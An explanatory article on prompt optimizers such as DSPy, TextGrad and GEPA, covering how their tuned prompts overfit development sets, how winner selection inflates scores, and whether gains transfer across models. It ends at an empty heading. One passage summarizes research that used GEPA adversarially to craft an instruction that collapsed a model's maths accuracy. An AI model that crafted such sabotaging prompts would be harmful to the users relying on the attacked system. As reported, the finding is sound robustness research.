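# Do automatically optimized prompts and pipelines keep their gains on new inputs and new models?

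## What is being tuned, and what would it mean for a gain to hold?

A language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. The wording of the prompt affects how well the model does a task. Developers used to improve prompts by hand, trying a phrase and checking the results. A prompt optimizer is a program that automates this work. It proposes changes to a system's prompts or structure and keeps those that score higher on a metric, a rule that turns each output into a number. Frameworks such as DSPy and TextGrad supply these optimizers. At the end of a run the developer has a new prompt and a higher score, but some or all of that increase may disappear when the system receives inputs that weren't used in the tuning or when the developer switches to a different model.

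### A small system and its adjustable parts

A system that answers factual questions from Wikipedia can be built from two language-model calls and a search engine. The first call turns the question into a search query, the search engine returns a few passages, and the second call uses the question and passages to write the answer. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, wrote such a system in about a dozen lines of code. Their version searches twice, so that the second query can draw on what the first search found. They tested it on HotPotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one article.

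Researchers call this a compound system, which consists of several language-model calls, often with tools or retrieval, joined by fixed control logic. Each call is a module with its own prompt. The question answerer has one module that writes queries and another that writes answers, and four things about it can be changed.

Instructions are the most obvious thing to tune. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the optimizer of that name, shows the prompt of a query-writing module before and after tuning. The starting prompt is one line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query", where summary_1 is a summary of what the first search found. The tuned prompt fills most of a page. It explains that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question asks about, warns against paraphrasing the question, and gives examples. In one, the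 summary reports the population of a small civil parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the query should target the region, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". Much of this is sound general advice about searching, but the Madeira example looks more like something taken from one particular question, and a prompt can accumulate many such examples.

Demonstrations are worked examples, each an input with a good output, that the prompt includes for the model to imitate. An optimizer can search for the set that helps most. *Optimizers*, the DSPy framework's guide to choosing an optimizer, warns that tuned demonstrations tend to overfit, because a set chosen on 50 examples is fitted to those 50, while rewritten instructions tend to transfer better. The guide offers this as a default, not a fixed rule.

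A developer or an optimizer can also change the structure, for example by adding a module that checks the answer against the passages or by dropping the second search. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 26 methods, divides the field by whether a method changes the structure. Fixed-structure methods adjust only what is inside each module, while flexible-structure methods also change the number of modules, the connections between them and the kinds of operation they perform.

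Finally, there is the choice of model behind each module. A cheap model might write the queries and a stronger one the answers.

Prompt optimizers don't change a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. Changing those is a separate technique called fine-tuning, which DSPy also offers. Because the weights stay fixed, prompt optimizers work even with models that a company offers only as an online service. The optimizer's results are therefore all in the prompts and the pipeline's structure, as text or code that a developer can copy and use with another model.

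### The metric and the three kinds of example

For the question answerer, the metric can be 1 if the answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 if not. Other tasks need more elaborate rules. DSPy's tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* scores each haiku its program writes on eight conditions, including the syllable count of each line and the use of the present tense. A rollout is one run of the system on one example, together with its score. Rollouts take time and money, so every optimizer works within a budget of them.

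Agrawal and colleagues state the goal of the optimizer formally. Let Φ be the system, x an input, m the information needed for scoring (such as the reference answer) and μ a metric between 0 and 1. The optimizer should maximize the expected value of μ(Φ(x), m) over the whole distribution of tasks that the system will face. No optimizer can compute that expectation, since nobody holds all the questions that users will ask. Lee and colleagues write down what an optimizer can compute instead, the average over N examples in hand:

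(1/N) · Σ μ(Φ(qᵢ), mᵢ)

A change to a prompt can raise this average while leaving the expectation unchanged or lowering it. Developers therefore divide their examples by purpose.

The optimizer uses *feedback examples* to draft new prompts. In the HotPotQA experiment of Agrawal and colleagues, it runs the system on a few of these questions and collects a note on which relevant articles the search has missed so far. A language model then uses the note to rewrite the prompt. The optimizer uses *selection examples* to rank the drafts. In the same experiment, it may use the scores on these examples but not their contents. Feedback examples and selection examples together form the development set. The developer uses *test examples* only to measure how well the system performs with the finished prompt.

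Names vary between papers, but many authors call the feedback examples the training set and the selection examples the validation set. The published "development score" is usually the score on the selection examples. Set sizes also vary. Agrawal and colleagues used 150 feedback, 300 selection and 300 test questions for HotPotQA. DSPy's guidance is to collect at least 300 examples, though 30 can already help, and to use 20% for feedback and 80% for selection. This is roughly the reverse of the usual split for training neural networks. Selection gets the larger share because it takes many scores to rank two similar prompts, while a few failures can be enough to suggest a better instruction.

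The boundaries are easy to breach. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) describes an optimizer that also uses the selection examples for drafting from the second round on, so the paper treats the score on them as a tuning measure, not as independent evidence. Mitra and Mahmud also breached the boundary deliberately with an earlier variant of the optimizer, on the task of deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. With 64 test cases kept apart, tuning raised the number of correct answers from 44 to 47. When the optimizer received the same 64 cases as feedback, the number rose to 61, or 95.3%. This was a single diagnostic run, but the cause of the jump is clear enough. The optimizer had used the cases to develop the prompt, so the score on them no longer measured performance on unseen cases.

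### Four ways to measure the change

Suppose the question answerer's starting prompt scores 60 on the development set and 55 on the test set, and the tuned prompt scores 78 and 63. Four quantities describe the outcome.

- The *apparent gain* is the tuned prompt's score minus the starting prompt's score, both on the development set: 78 − 60 = 18.
- The *held-out gain* is the same difference on the test set: 63 − 55 = 8.
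- The *optimism* is the apparent gain minus the held-out gain: 18 − 8 = 10. It is the part of the improvement that does not carry over to the test set.
- The *generalization gap* is the tuned prompt's development score minus its test score: 78 − 63 = 15.

The gap exceeds the optimism by 5 points because the starting prompt scored 60 on one set and 55 on the other before any tuning. In general, the gap equals the optimism plus the difference between the starting prompt's scores on the two sets. That difference may be due to harder test questions or to chance. The optimizer did not cause it, so a large gap alone does not show that tuning went wrong.

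The example also shows that an overfitted prompt can still be an improvement. The tuned prompt beats the starting prompt by 18 points on the development set and by 8 on the test set. A developer choosing between the two should use the held-out gain. The optimism, here 10 points, helps the developer judge how far to trust the next development score from the same procedure.

Published results show how differently the four quantities can turn out. In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud tuned prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini on the hearsay task and on IFBench, a benchmark of instructions with checkable constraints, such as using a word at least three times. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect false citations, includes an experiment that tuned a checking prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 200 selection examples and tested it on 831 others.

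| Case | Development score | Test score | Apparent gain | Held-out gain | Optimism | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 60 → 78 | 55 → 63 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 15 |
| Hearsay (Mitra and Mahmud) | 76.0 → 96.0 | 71.4 → 73.5 | 20.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 22.5 |
| IFBench (Mitra and Mahmud) | 57.1 → 71.4 | 42.9 → 66.7 | 14.3 | 23.8 | −9.5 | 4.8 |
| Citation checker (*HALLMARK*) | 70.0 → 80.0 | 70.2 → 76.1 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |

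On the hearsay task, the 20-point gain on the development side shrank to one more correct answer among 49 test cases, or about 2 points. On IFBench, the held-out gain was larger than the apparent gain, so the optimism was negative. This doesn't show that tuning works better on new inputs, because Mitra and Mahmud ran the experiment once with 14 selection examples, each worth 7 points. With sets this small, the four quantities are rough estimates. The citation checker's estimates use more data, and its two sets were about equally hard for the starting prompt, so its gap and optimism are nearly equal.

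### Four claims that one score can seem to support

"The tuned prompt is better" can mean at least four things, and reports often run them together.

A claimed gain can mean that the prompt is better on the development set. This claim is the easiest to establish and the least useful. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) argues that an optimizer with a large enough budget and a fixed set of examples can find changes that raise the score on that set without helping on any task outside it. Small sets can also hide real differences. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares two tuned versions of a system that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Both scored 16 out of 24 on the development set, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out examples.

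A gain that holds can mean that the prompt is better on new inputs of the same kind. Testing this requires test examples from the same source as the development set, ideally separated at random. Agrawal and colleagues shuffled the 368 mathematics questions in LiveBench-Math and split them into three equal parts, so the held-out gain measures improvement on new questions of the same kind. However, such a test evaluates only one prompt. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a tuned prompt raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% on 250 held-out mathematics problems, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The paper notes that this result applies to the prompt from that run and does not show that another run of the optimizer would do as well.

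A gain can hold under distribution shift, meaning that the tuned prompt is still better when inputs differ systematically from those used for tuning, for example because they are harder, cover another subject or come from a new group of users. *TextReg* (2026) points out that a tuned prompt may hold up on held-out examples from the original source and still get worse on harder or related tasks. It is not always clear whether a test set measures performance on the original source or under shift. For AIME, an American mathematics competition, Agrawal and colleagues tuned on problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested on those from 2025. For IFBench, they tuned on one collection of constraints and tested on 58 new ones. They report both results as test scores alongside the one from LiveBench-Math, although the IFBench result in particular measures performance under shift.

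This affects how to interpret a generalization gap. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) studied simpler optimizers using the protocol of Agrawal and colleagues. On IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini, the winning prompt scored 96.7 on the selection examples and 51.5 on the test set, a gap of 45.2 points. Chen attributes such gaps to choosing a winner on a small set where scores are already near the maximum. The unfamiliar constraints in the test set probably explain part of this gap too. The starting prompt scored 48.1 on the same test set, so the winning prompt still gained about 3 points on held-out inputs. For reasons like this, Chen recommends judging optimizers by held-out performance.

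The fourth meaning is that the tuned prompt is better on another model. The source model is the one the prompt was tuned on, and the target model is the one that later runs it. The *transfer gain* is the target model's score with the tuned prompt minus its score with the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score over six benchmarks was 62.0 with the tuned prompts and 53.0 with the starting prompts, a transfer gain of 9.0. Tuning directly on GPT-4.1 Mini gave a gain of 12.2. A transfer gain can also be negative, in which case the starting prompt is the better choice. Developers may face this question even if they never planned to switch models because, as DSPy warns, wording that works on today's model can stop working when the provider updates it.

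These differences matter for safety. A company might tune the prompt of a filter that screens messages for abuse, and approve the filter because its development score went up. The filter would then run on messages from other users and, after some months, on a newer model. The company relied on a claim about the development set, but protecting users depends on the other three claims. Model updates alone can change a filter's behavior. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), whose study of toxicity detection Mitra and Mahmud cite, found that 10.9% of individual predictions got worse across updates to hosted models.

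A real gain on held-out data can still hide a loss that matters. The citation checker in *HALLMARK* improved on the test set by a metric that weighs missed fake citations and false alarms equally. The share of valid citations it wrongly flagged fell from 46.8% to 22.4%, but the share of fake citations it caught also fell, from 87.1% to 74.6%.

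## How do DSPy's optimizers and TextGrad choose a prompt?

A prompt optimizer generates candidate prompts and selects one. Both steps use the development set, so both can fit the prompt to those particular examples. How this happens depends on the optimizer's design. DSPy includes three of the main designs (bootstrapped demonstrations, MIPROv2 and GEPA), and TextGrad, a separate framework, uses a fourth.

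### The problem that the optimizers share

Agrawal and colleagues add a budget to the goal stated earlier. The optimizer searches for a set of module prompts Π that solves this problem:

maximize E[μ(Φ(x; Π), m)] for (x, m) drawn from T, using at most B rollouts

T is the distribution of tasks the system will face, B is the rollout budget, and the other symbols are as before. The optimizer receives only scores on development examples, and each score uses one rollout.

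*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced MIPRO, the predecessor of MIPROv2. It defines the goal as the highest average score on a training set, which an optimizer can measure. The prompt that meets this goal is also the best prompt for T only if prompts rank the same on the training set and on T.

Finding the prompt that scores highest on the metric is hard because there are far too many possible prompts to try, so the optimizer has to draft a small number of good ones. The metric also scores only the final output, so when the question answerer gets a question wrong, a score of 0 doesn't show whether the search query or the written answer caused the error. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

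Early optimizers often used the same examples to generate prompts and to choose among them. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, which gives a language model a list of earlier instructions with their scores and asks for a better one. By default, OPRO set aside no validation set, so it also chose the final instruction by its score on the training examples. The paper defended this with an experiment that used equal training, validation and test sets, in which validation accuracy rose and fell along with training accuracy. It argued that if every candidate overfits to a similar extent, the one with the highest training score is still the best choice. However, that score would overestimate the instruction's accuracy on new inputs.

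Like OPRO, *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) did not use a separate validation set to choose prompts. The paper tested this choice on two tasks by setting a validation set aside, and found a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.55 between training and validation accuracy, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It took this as support for doing without a validation set, but with a correlation of about 0.5, the best prompt on the training examples could easily be an ordinary one on others. Later optimizers accept a separate set of examples for choosing the prompt, although in DSPy it is often optional.

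### Bootstrapped demonstrations

DSPy's BootstrapFewShot writes no instructions. It builds demonstrations from the system's own successful runs.

For the question answerer, the optimizer takes a training question, runs the whole system and checks the final answer with the metric. If the answer passes, the optimizer saves the trace, a record of what each module received and produced. The question and search query become a demonstration for the query-writing module, and the question, passages and answer become one for the answering module. The developer therefore needs reference answers but no reference queries. A copy of the system produces these runs by default, but the developer can use a stronger model as the "teacher".

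DSPy's guide *BootstrapFewShot family* says that, by default, each module gets up to four demonstrations from successful runs, and raw labeled examples from the training set fill the remaining places, up to 16 in all. The teacher's prompt can also contain training examples, so the optimizer removes the current example from it before each run to prevent the teacher from passing by copying the answer.

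A single pass may produce a poor set of demonstrations, so DSPy also offers a version with random search. It builds 16 candidate systems by default. One has no demonstrations, one has only raw labeled examples, and one uses the training examples in their original order. The others shuffle the examples and vary the number of demonstrations. The optimizer scores every candidate on the selection set and returns the best. This is generate-and-select, the simplest kind of search, in which the scores of earlier candidates don't affect how later ones are built.

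These prompts include development examples as demonstrations. The metric checks only the final answer, so a run can pass even if its search query was bad, for instance because the model could answer without the search results. The bad query then becomes an example to imitate. If the metric is unreliable, as it can be when another language model does the grading, the choice of demonstrations depends partly on chance.

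The ranking can also go wrong if the developer supplies no selection set. The random-search version then ranks its candidates on the training examples, some of which may be in the prompt with their answers. With 30 training examples and 16 demonstrations, the prompt could contain the answers to more than half of the questions used for the ranking.

### MIPROv2

MIPROv2 tunes instructions and demonstrations together. Its current documentation in DSPy describes three stages.

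In the first stage, the optimizer bootstraps several sets of demonstrations for each module, as above. In the second, a language model drafts several instructions for each module. Its input includes a summary of the training data, a summary of the program's code, some of the bootstrapped demonstrations and, to make the drafts more varied, a randomly chosen tip such as "be creative" or "be concise".

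The third stage searches for the best combination. At the largest preset budget, MIPROv2 drafts 18 instructions and 18 demonstration sets, which gives 18 × 18 = 324 combinations for one module and 324² = 104,976 for a system with two. The optimizer can't test them all, so it uses Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the scores so far and uses it to pick a promising combination for the next trial. MIPROv2 deals with credit assignment through this search: if trials with a certain query-writing instruction tend to score well whatever the other choices are, the search will favor that instruction.

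Each trial scores a combination on only a minibatch, a random sample of the selection set with 35 examples by default. At regular intervals, the optimizer takes the combination with the best average so far and scores it on the whole selection set. It finally returns the combination with the highest full score. A combination therefore can't be selected on the basis of one lucky minibatch alone, but the full scores come from the same examples as the minibatches.

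MIPROv2 can overfit in all the ways bootstrapping can, and in two more. Its summary of the training data can carry accidental features of those examples into the instructions, and it uses the selection examples to rank many more combinations. However, it picks instructions from a fixed list and can't use their scores to write better ones. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues describe this as a shortcoming, but it also limits how closely an instruction can adapt to the selection examples.

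Their experiments with the original MIPRO show roughly how much these risks matter when data is plentiful. They tuned systems running on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with 500 training examples for the larger tasks, and chose the final version by its score on those same examples. Results were averaged over five runs. On HotPotQA, the training score rose from 35.4 to 49.0 and the test score from 36.1 to 46.4, so 10.3 points of the 13.6-point training gain carried over. On ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles with nested negation, the training gain was 17.6 points and the test gain was 10.3. On HoVer, which requires finding the Wikipedia articles that bear on a claim, the training gain was 14.5 points and the test gain was 13.7.

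MIPRO beat the other optimizers on five of the seven tasks. For most tasks, choosing demonstrations helped more than rewriting instructions. An exception was a version of HotPotQA in which the required answer format depended on whether the answer was a person, a date, a place or something else. An instruction can state all the branches of such a rule, which a few examples can't show. The starting prompt scored 6.0 on the test set. Tuning the demonstrations raised the score to 10.4, tuning the instructions raised it to 14.6, and tuning both raised it to 23.3.

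### TextGrad

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) models its optimizer on backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks. Backpropagation starts from the error in a network's output and works backward, calculating how a small change to each weight would affect that error. The results are called gradients, and TextGrad replaces them with written criticism.

For a system with one module, a round of TextGrad has four steps:

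1. The module answers a question, and the metric or a language model evaluates the answer.
2. A language model uses the evaluation to write a criticism of the answer.
3. Another call takes the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and explains how the prompt should change.
4. A final call rewrites the prompt accordingly.

In a longer pipeline, the criticism continues backward. In the question answerer, criticism of the final answer becomes criticism of the passages, then of the search query, and then of the prompt that produced the query. If v is any piece of text in the system and L is the final evaluation, the rule is:

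∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w), over every output w that v feeds into

In TextGrad's notation, which is borrowed from calculus, ∇ is a call to a language model, ∂L/∂w is the criticism of w, and ⋃ collects the criticisms into one list. A numerical gradient gives the direction in which a small step reduces the error, but a written criticism doesn't guarantee an improvement, so the new prompt may be worse than the old one. TextGrad therefore needs to test the new prompt on examples that weren't used to produce it.

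Yuksekgonul and colleagues tuned prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo with criticism from the stronger GPT-4o. They ran 12 rounds, each time revising the prompt in response to the answers to three randomly drawn training questions. After each round they scored the new prompt on a validation set and kept it only if it did better than the previous one. Two of the three tasks had 50 training, 100 validation and 100 test questions.

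TextGrad raised test accuracy on object counting from 77.8% to 91.9%, while DSPy's bootstrapped demonstrations reached 84.9%. The test had 100 questions, so chance could account for much of that 7-point lead. The two methods tied on the other two tasks, at 79.8% for sorting words and 81.1% for school mathematics. Both outperformed the starting prompt on all three tasks.

The starting prompt for object counting contained instructions to think step by step and put the answer on the last line. The tuned version adds instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities, check that each item is relevant to the question and double-check the total. It contains no training questions. TextGrad takes mostly rules from the development set, and a rule may suit the three questions it was based on but few others. The validation check catches such a rule only if it lowers the score on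 the 100 validation questions, which are reused for up to 12 successive prompts.

### GEPA

GEPA also uses written feedback to rewrite prompts, but it keeps many candidates instead of one. Agrawal and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Score the starting prompts on every selection example and put them in a pool of candidates.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool and one of its modules. The modules take turns.
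3. Run the candidate on three feedback examples. Record the trace, the scores and any written comments from the metric.
4. Give all this to a language model, the reflection model, which diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt for the module.
5. Run the edited system on the same three examples. Discard the edit unless the score improves.
6. Score a surviving edit on every selection example and add it to the pool.
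7. Repeat from step 2 until the rollout budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

Step 5 is a weak test because the reflection model's input included the same three examples, so an edit that states their answers could pass. Step 6 is more demanding because the reflection model has no access to the contents of the selection examples.

#### Picking the next candidate to edit

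An obvious way to carry out step 2 is to always edit the candidate with the highest average. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck: the optimizer finds one decent strategy and spends the rest of the budget failing to improve it. GEPA instead gives a chance to every candidate that is among the best on at least one selection example. Suppose the pool holds three candidates and there are four selection examples:

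| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every example and better on some. A has the top score on three examples and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B has a lower average, but it solves an example that A does not, and an edit of B may lead to a prompt that solves all four. If the run ended now, GEPA would return A. An optional Merge step can combine modules from two successful candidates.

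Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with simpler ones on four benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B. GEPA's rule raised the average test score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best candidate. On IFBench, always editing the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 before tuning to 30.4.

#### What enters the prompt

The reflection model works mainly from failures. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the metric's comments go into the model's input word for word, and by default GEPA leaves out examples with a perfect score. GEPA's standard instructions tell the model to include every "niche and domain specific" fact about the task in the new prompt, because the system may not have that information later. They also call for generalizable strategies.

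The query-writing prompt quoted earlier grew this way from one line to most of a page. The tuned version tells the model to look in the summary for related or broader topics, work out which one could supply the missing fact, and name it in the query along with the key details of the question. This procedure would help with almost any question that needs two searches. Another rule is to search for the album when the summary is about a song and the question asks for the album. That rule is useful only for some questions and probably comes from a single failure, like the one about Madeira. Such a rule does little harm when it doesn't apply, but it may account for part of the gain on the development set.

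GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that prompts in early rounds often contain material from the first examples and describes this as normal. Later rounds are supposed to turn that material into general rules. A developer who wants to prevent copying can customize the reflection step, for instance by forbidding specific values from the feedback.

An optimizer can also write the metric's rules into the prompt. In DSPy's haiku tutorial, the starting instruction for the final step was to write a classical haiku from the given inputs. The tuned instruction specifies exact syllable counts, the present tense, few adjectives, few articles and no first-person pronouns, all of which the metric checks. Tuning raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, from 78.1% to 90.1%, above the 82.4% that the larger GPT-5.4 scored without tuning. This kind of gain should hold for new haiku requests,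 since the same rules apply to all of them, but it would mean less to a reader who judges haiku by other standards.

GEPA chooses a winner by scoring all candidates on the same set of questions, and the rule in step 2 uses the same questions to steer the search. In the HotPotQA experiment with Qwen3-8B, the budget of 6,871 rollouts would cover at most 22 complete passes over the 300 selection questions, so the number of candidates is modest.

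### GEPA's results against MIPROv2 and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks with two models. On each benchmark, they kept GEPA's number of rollouts within roughly 10% of MIPROv2's, and they gave TextGrad the same budget. On Qwen3-8B, whose weights are open, they also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. GRPO ran the system 12 times on each example and compared the scores within each group. It received 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

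The table shows test scores. PUPA measures how well a system uses an outside model to answer private requests while keeping personal information from that model.

| System | HotPotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | AIME 2025 | LiveBench-Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | | | | | | | |
| Starting prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 27.3 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 38.0 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
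| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 20.0 | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| **GPT-4.1 Mini** | | | | | | | |
| Starting prompts | 38.0 | 47.8 | 46.3 | 78.6 | 49.3 | 58.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 58.0 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 83.4 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | 62.3 | 48.6 | 47.7 | 85.7 | 46.7 | 63.8 | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 69.0 | 52.7 | 51.7 | 94.5 | 59.3 | 64.1 | 65.2 |

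GEPA had the highest average score with both models. On Qwen3-8B, its average was 6 points above GRPO's and about 7 above MIPROv2's. On GPT-4.1 Mini, it was 6.5 points above MIPROv2's. GRPO scored higher on AIME, 38.0 to 32.0, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, each run five times, so the difference amounts to fewer than two problems. GEPA's gains also varied widely by benchmark. With GPT-4.1 Mini, it gained 31 points on HotPotQA but about 5 each on IFBench and HoVer.

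Tuning can also make a system worse on new inputs. In these held-out tests, MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3-8B's score on three of the six benchmarks, and TextGrad lowered GPT-4.1 Mini's score on AIME. The optimizers had chosen those prompts for their high scores on other examples.

Some of GEPA's lead over GRPO and MIPROv2 may come from better information rather than a better search method. GEPA received written feedback, such as which articles the system had failed to retrieve, while the other two learn only from scores. Feedback can't explain the whole lead, since TextGrad also received it and gained half as much as GEPA, though TextGrad didn't get separate comments for each module. The rollout counts also leave out calls to the reflection model. According to DSPy's guide, these calls can cost more than the rollouts when the reflection model is large and the system runs on a small one. The table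 has only one score per optimizer and benchmark, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, searching for an instruction that describes the task correctly but makes a model fail. They tuned it with GPT-5 Mini on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. On the 2025 problems, accuracy was 76% with a plain prompt and 10% with the harmful one. The harmful prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins into the instructions for formatting the answer. In most responses, the model copied the placeholder from those instructions where the answer should have been. The effect carried over to new problems, probably because every response has to follow the format, whatever the mathematics. The haiku rules also apply to every input.

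### How to divide the examples

The official recommendations for splitting the examples differ. DSPy's general guide suggests using 20% for feedback and 80% for selection. The GEPA team recommends 80% for feedback and 20% for selection if there are more than 200 examples, and equal halves if there are fewer. Agrawal and colleagues used neither of the unequal splits in their experiments. They had 150 feedback and 300 selection examples for three benchmarks, and equal numbers of each for the other three.

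DSPy's code for GEPA recommends the smallest selection set that still matches the tasks the system will face, because GEPA uses most of its rollouts on that set. Every edit that passes the test on three examples is then run on the full selection set. A smaller selection set leaves rollouts for more candidates, and a larger feedback set gives the reflection model more kinds of failure to learn from. MIPROv2 has less use for a large feedback set because it needs training examples mainly for demonstrations and a summary.

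A small selection set makes the ranking of prompts less reliable. With 300 examples, DSPy's general split leaves 240 for selection and the GEPA team's split leaves 60. If a prompt's true accuracy is 60%, the standard deviation of its score is about 3 points with 240 examples and about 6 with 60. Many of the differences between the prompts an optimizer compares are smaller than that.

Both sources recommend using separate examples for feedback and selection. If a developer supplies only one set, GEPA uses it for both purposes, and DSPy's code prints a warning that this makes the prompts overfit. Using one set is meant for developers who want the best possible solutions to a fixed list of problems rather than new ones. For every other use, DSPy's general guide also recommends a held-out test set.

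## Why does the winning prompt's score overstate its quality?

The winning prompt's development score can be too high for two reasons. The first is lucky selection. The optimizer ranks many prompts by noisy scores, so the top prompt has usually had some good luck. The second is example-specific content, which means the optimizer writes facts or rules into the prompt that fit the development examples and little else. Lucky selection happens even when every candidate is sensible and none contains anything from the examples. A short calculation gives the approximate size of the effect of lucky selection.

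### How much luck adds

Suppose an optimizer drafts K prompts that are all equally good, with a true accuracy p of 70%, and scores each on n = 50 selection examples. A single prompt's score is right on average, but it varies around 70% with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points.

The optimizer returns the prompt with the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, that score exceeds the true accuracy on average by

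inflation ≈ standard error × κ(K),

where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For K = 20, κ is about 1.87, so the inflation is 6.5 × 1.87 ≈ 12 points. The winner scores about 82% on the selection examples and 70% on new ones. Choosing it did no harm, since the other 19 prompts are no better, but the apparent gain isn't real.

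| Candidates (K) | κ(K) | Inflation, n = 50 | Inflation, n = 300 | Inflation, n = 50, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12.1 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 16.3 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

Going from 20 candidates to 100 adds only 4 points to the inflation at n = 50, because κ grows slowly with the number of candidates. The inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using six times as many examples divides it by about 2.4. The starting prompt's score isn't inflated this way, because that prompt wasn't chosen for its score on these examples. The measured gain over the starting prompt is therefore overstated, on average, by the full inflation in the winner's score.

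The last column accounts for the candidates answering the same questions. If the selection set happens to contain many easy questions, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one prompt beat another. If the errors in the candidates' scores have a correlation of ρ, only a fraction 1 − ρ of their variance is specific to each prompt, and the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 that factor is 0.45, which reduces 12 points of inflation to about 5.

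In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. They estimated that 44% to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains was specific to each candidate rather than shared across candidates. Inflation scales with the square root of that share, so it would be about 66% to 77% of what independent errors would produce.

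Candidate prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, the same as the noise at n = 50, and the errors are independent. The winner's score will then be about 17 points above the average candidate's true accuracy, with half of that lead due to better quality and half to luck. With less noise, a larger share of the lead is real. In Hu and Tang's experiments, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real when the selection set had 16 examples. Given the actual spread of candidate quality, their model predicted this share to within about 3 percentage points on average across nine settings.

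Selection can also accept harmful edits. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the standard error of its comparison with the current prompt is also 5 points. The edit has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, its measured gain averages about 2.6 points, even though its true effect is a loss of 5. Most edits may be harmful. Hu and Tang found that, after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they started from.

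### Comparing a real gain with luck

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* used the same idea for a rough check on actual runs of GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of guidance placed in the model's context. For each run on a DeepSeek model, the study took the score difference between the chosen version and the starting version on every selection example, then shifted these differences to average zero. It randomly flipped their signs to simulate candidates with no real advantage, kept the best of k simulated candidates, and repeated this 20,000 times.

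| Run | Selection examples | Candidates (k) | Typical gain from luck | 95th percentile | Observed gain | Change on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotPotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotPotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, mathematics | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, mathematics | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Applying the expected-maximum formula to the spread of score differences from each run gives almost the same typical values as the simulation. Only GEPA's gain on mathematics was larger than luck would usually produce, and only that gain clearly held on the test set. Picking the best of 20 useless candidates would often produce a gain as large as SkillOpt's 6 points on mathematics.

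Four runs are too few to establish a reliable threshold, and a run on a Qwen model shows how the check could fail. In that run, SkillOpt raised the selection score on HotPotQA from 62.0 to 77.6, a much larger gain than in any of the DeepSeek runs, but the test score fell by 3.2 points. The study did not include the simulation for that case, but a gain that large suggests that something besides lucky selection was involved.

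### A limit for a fixed list of prompts

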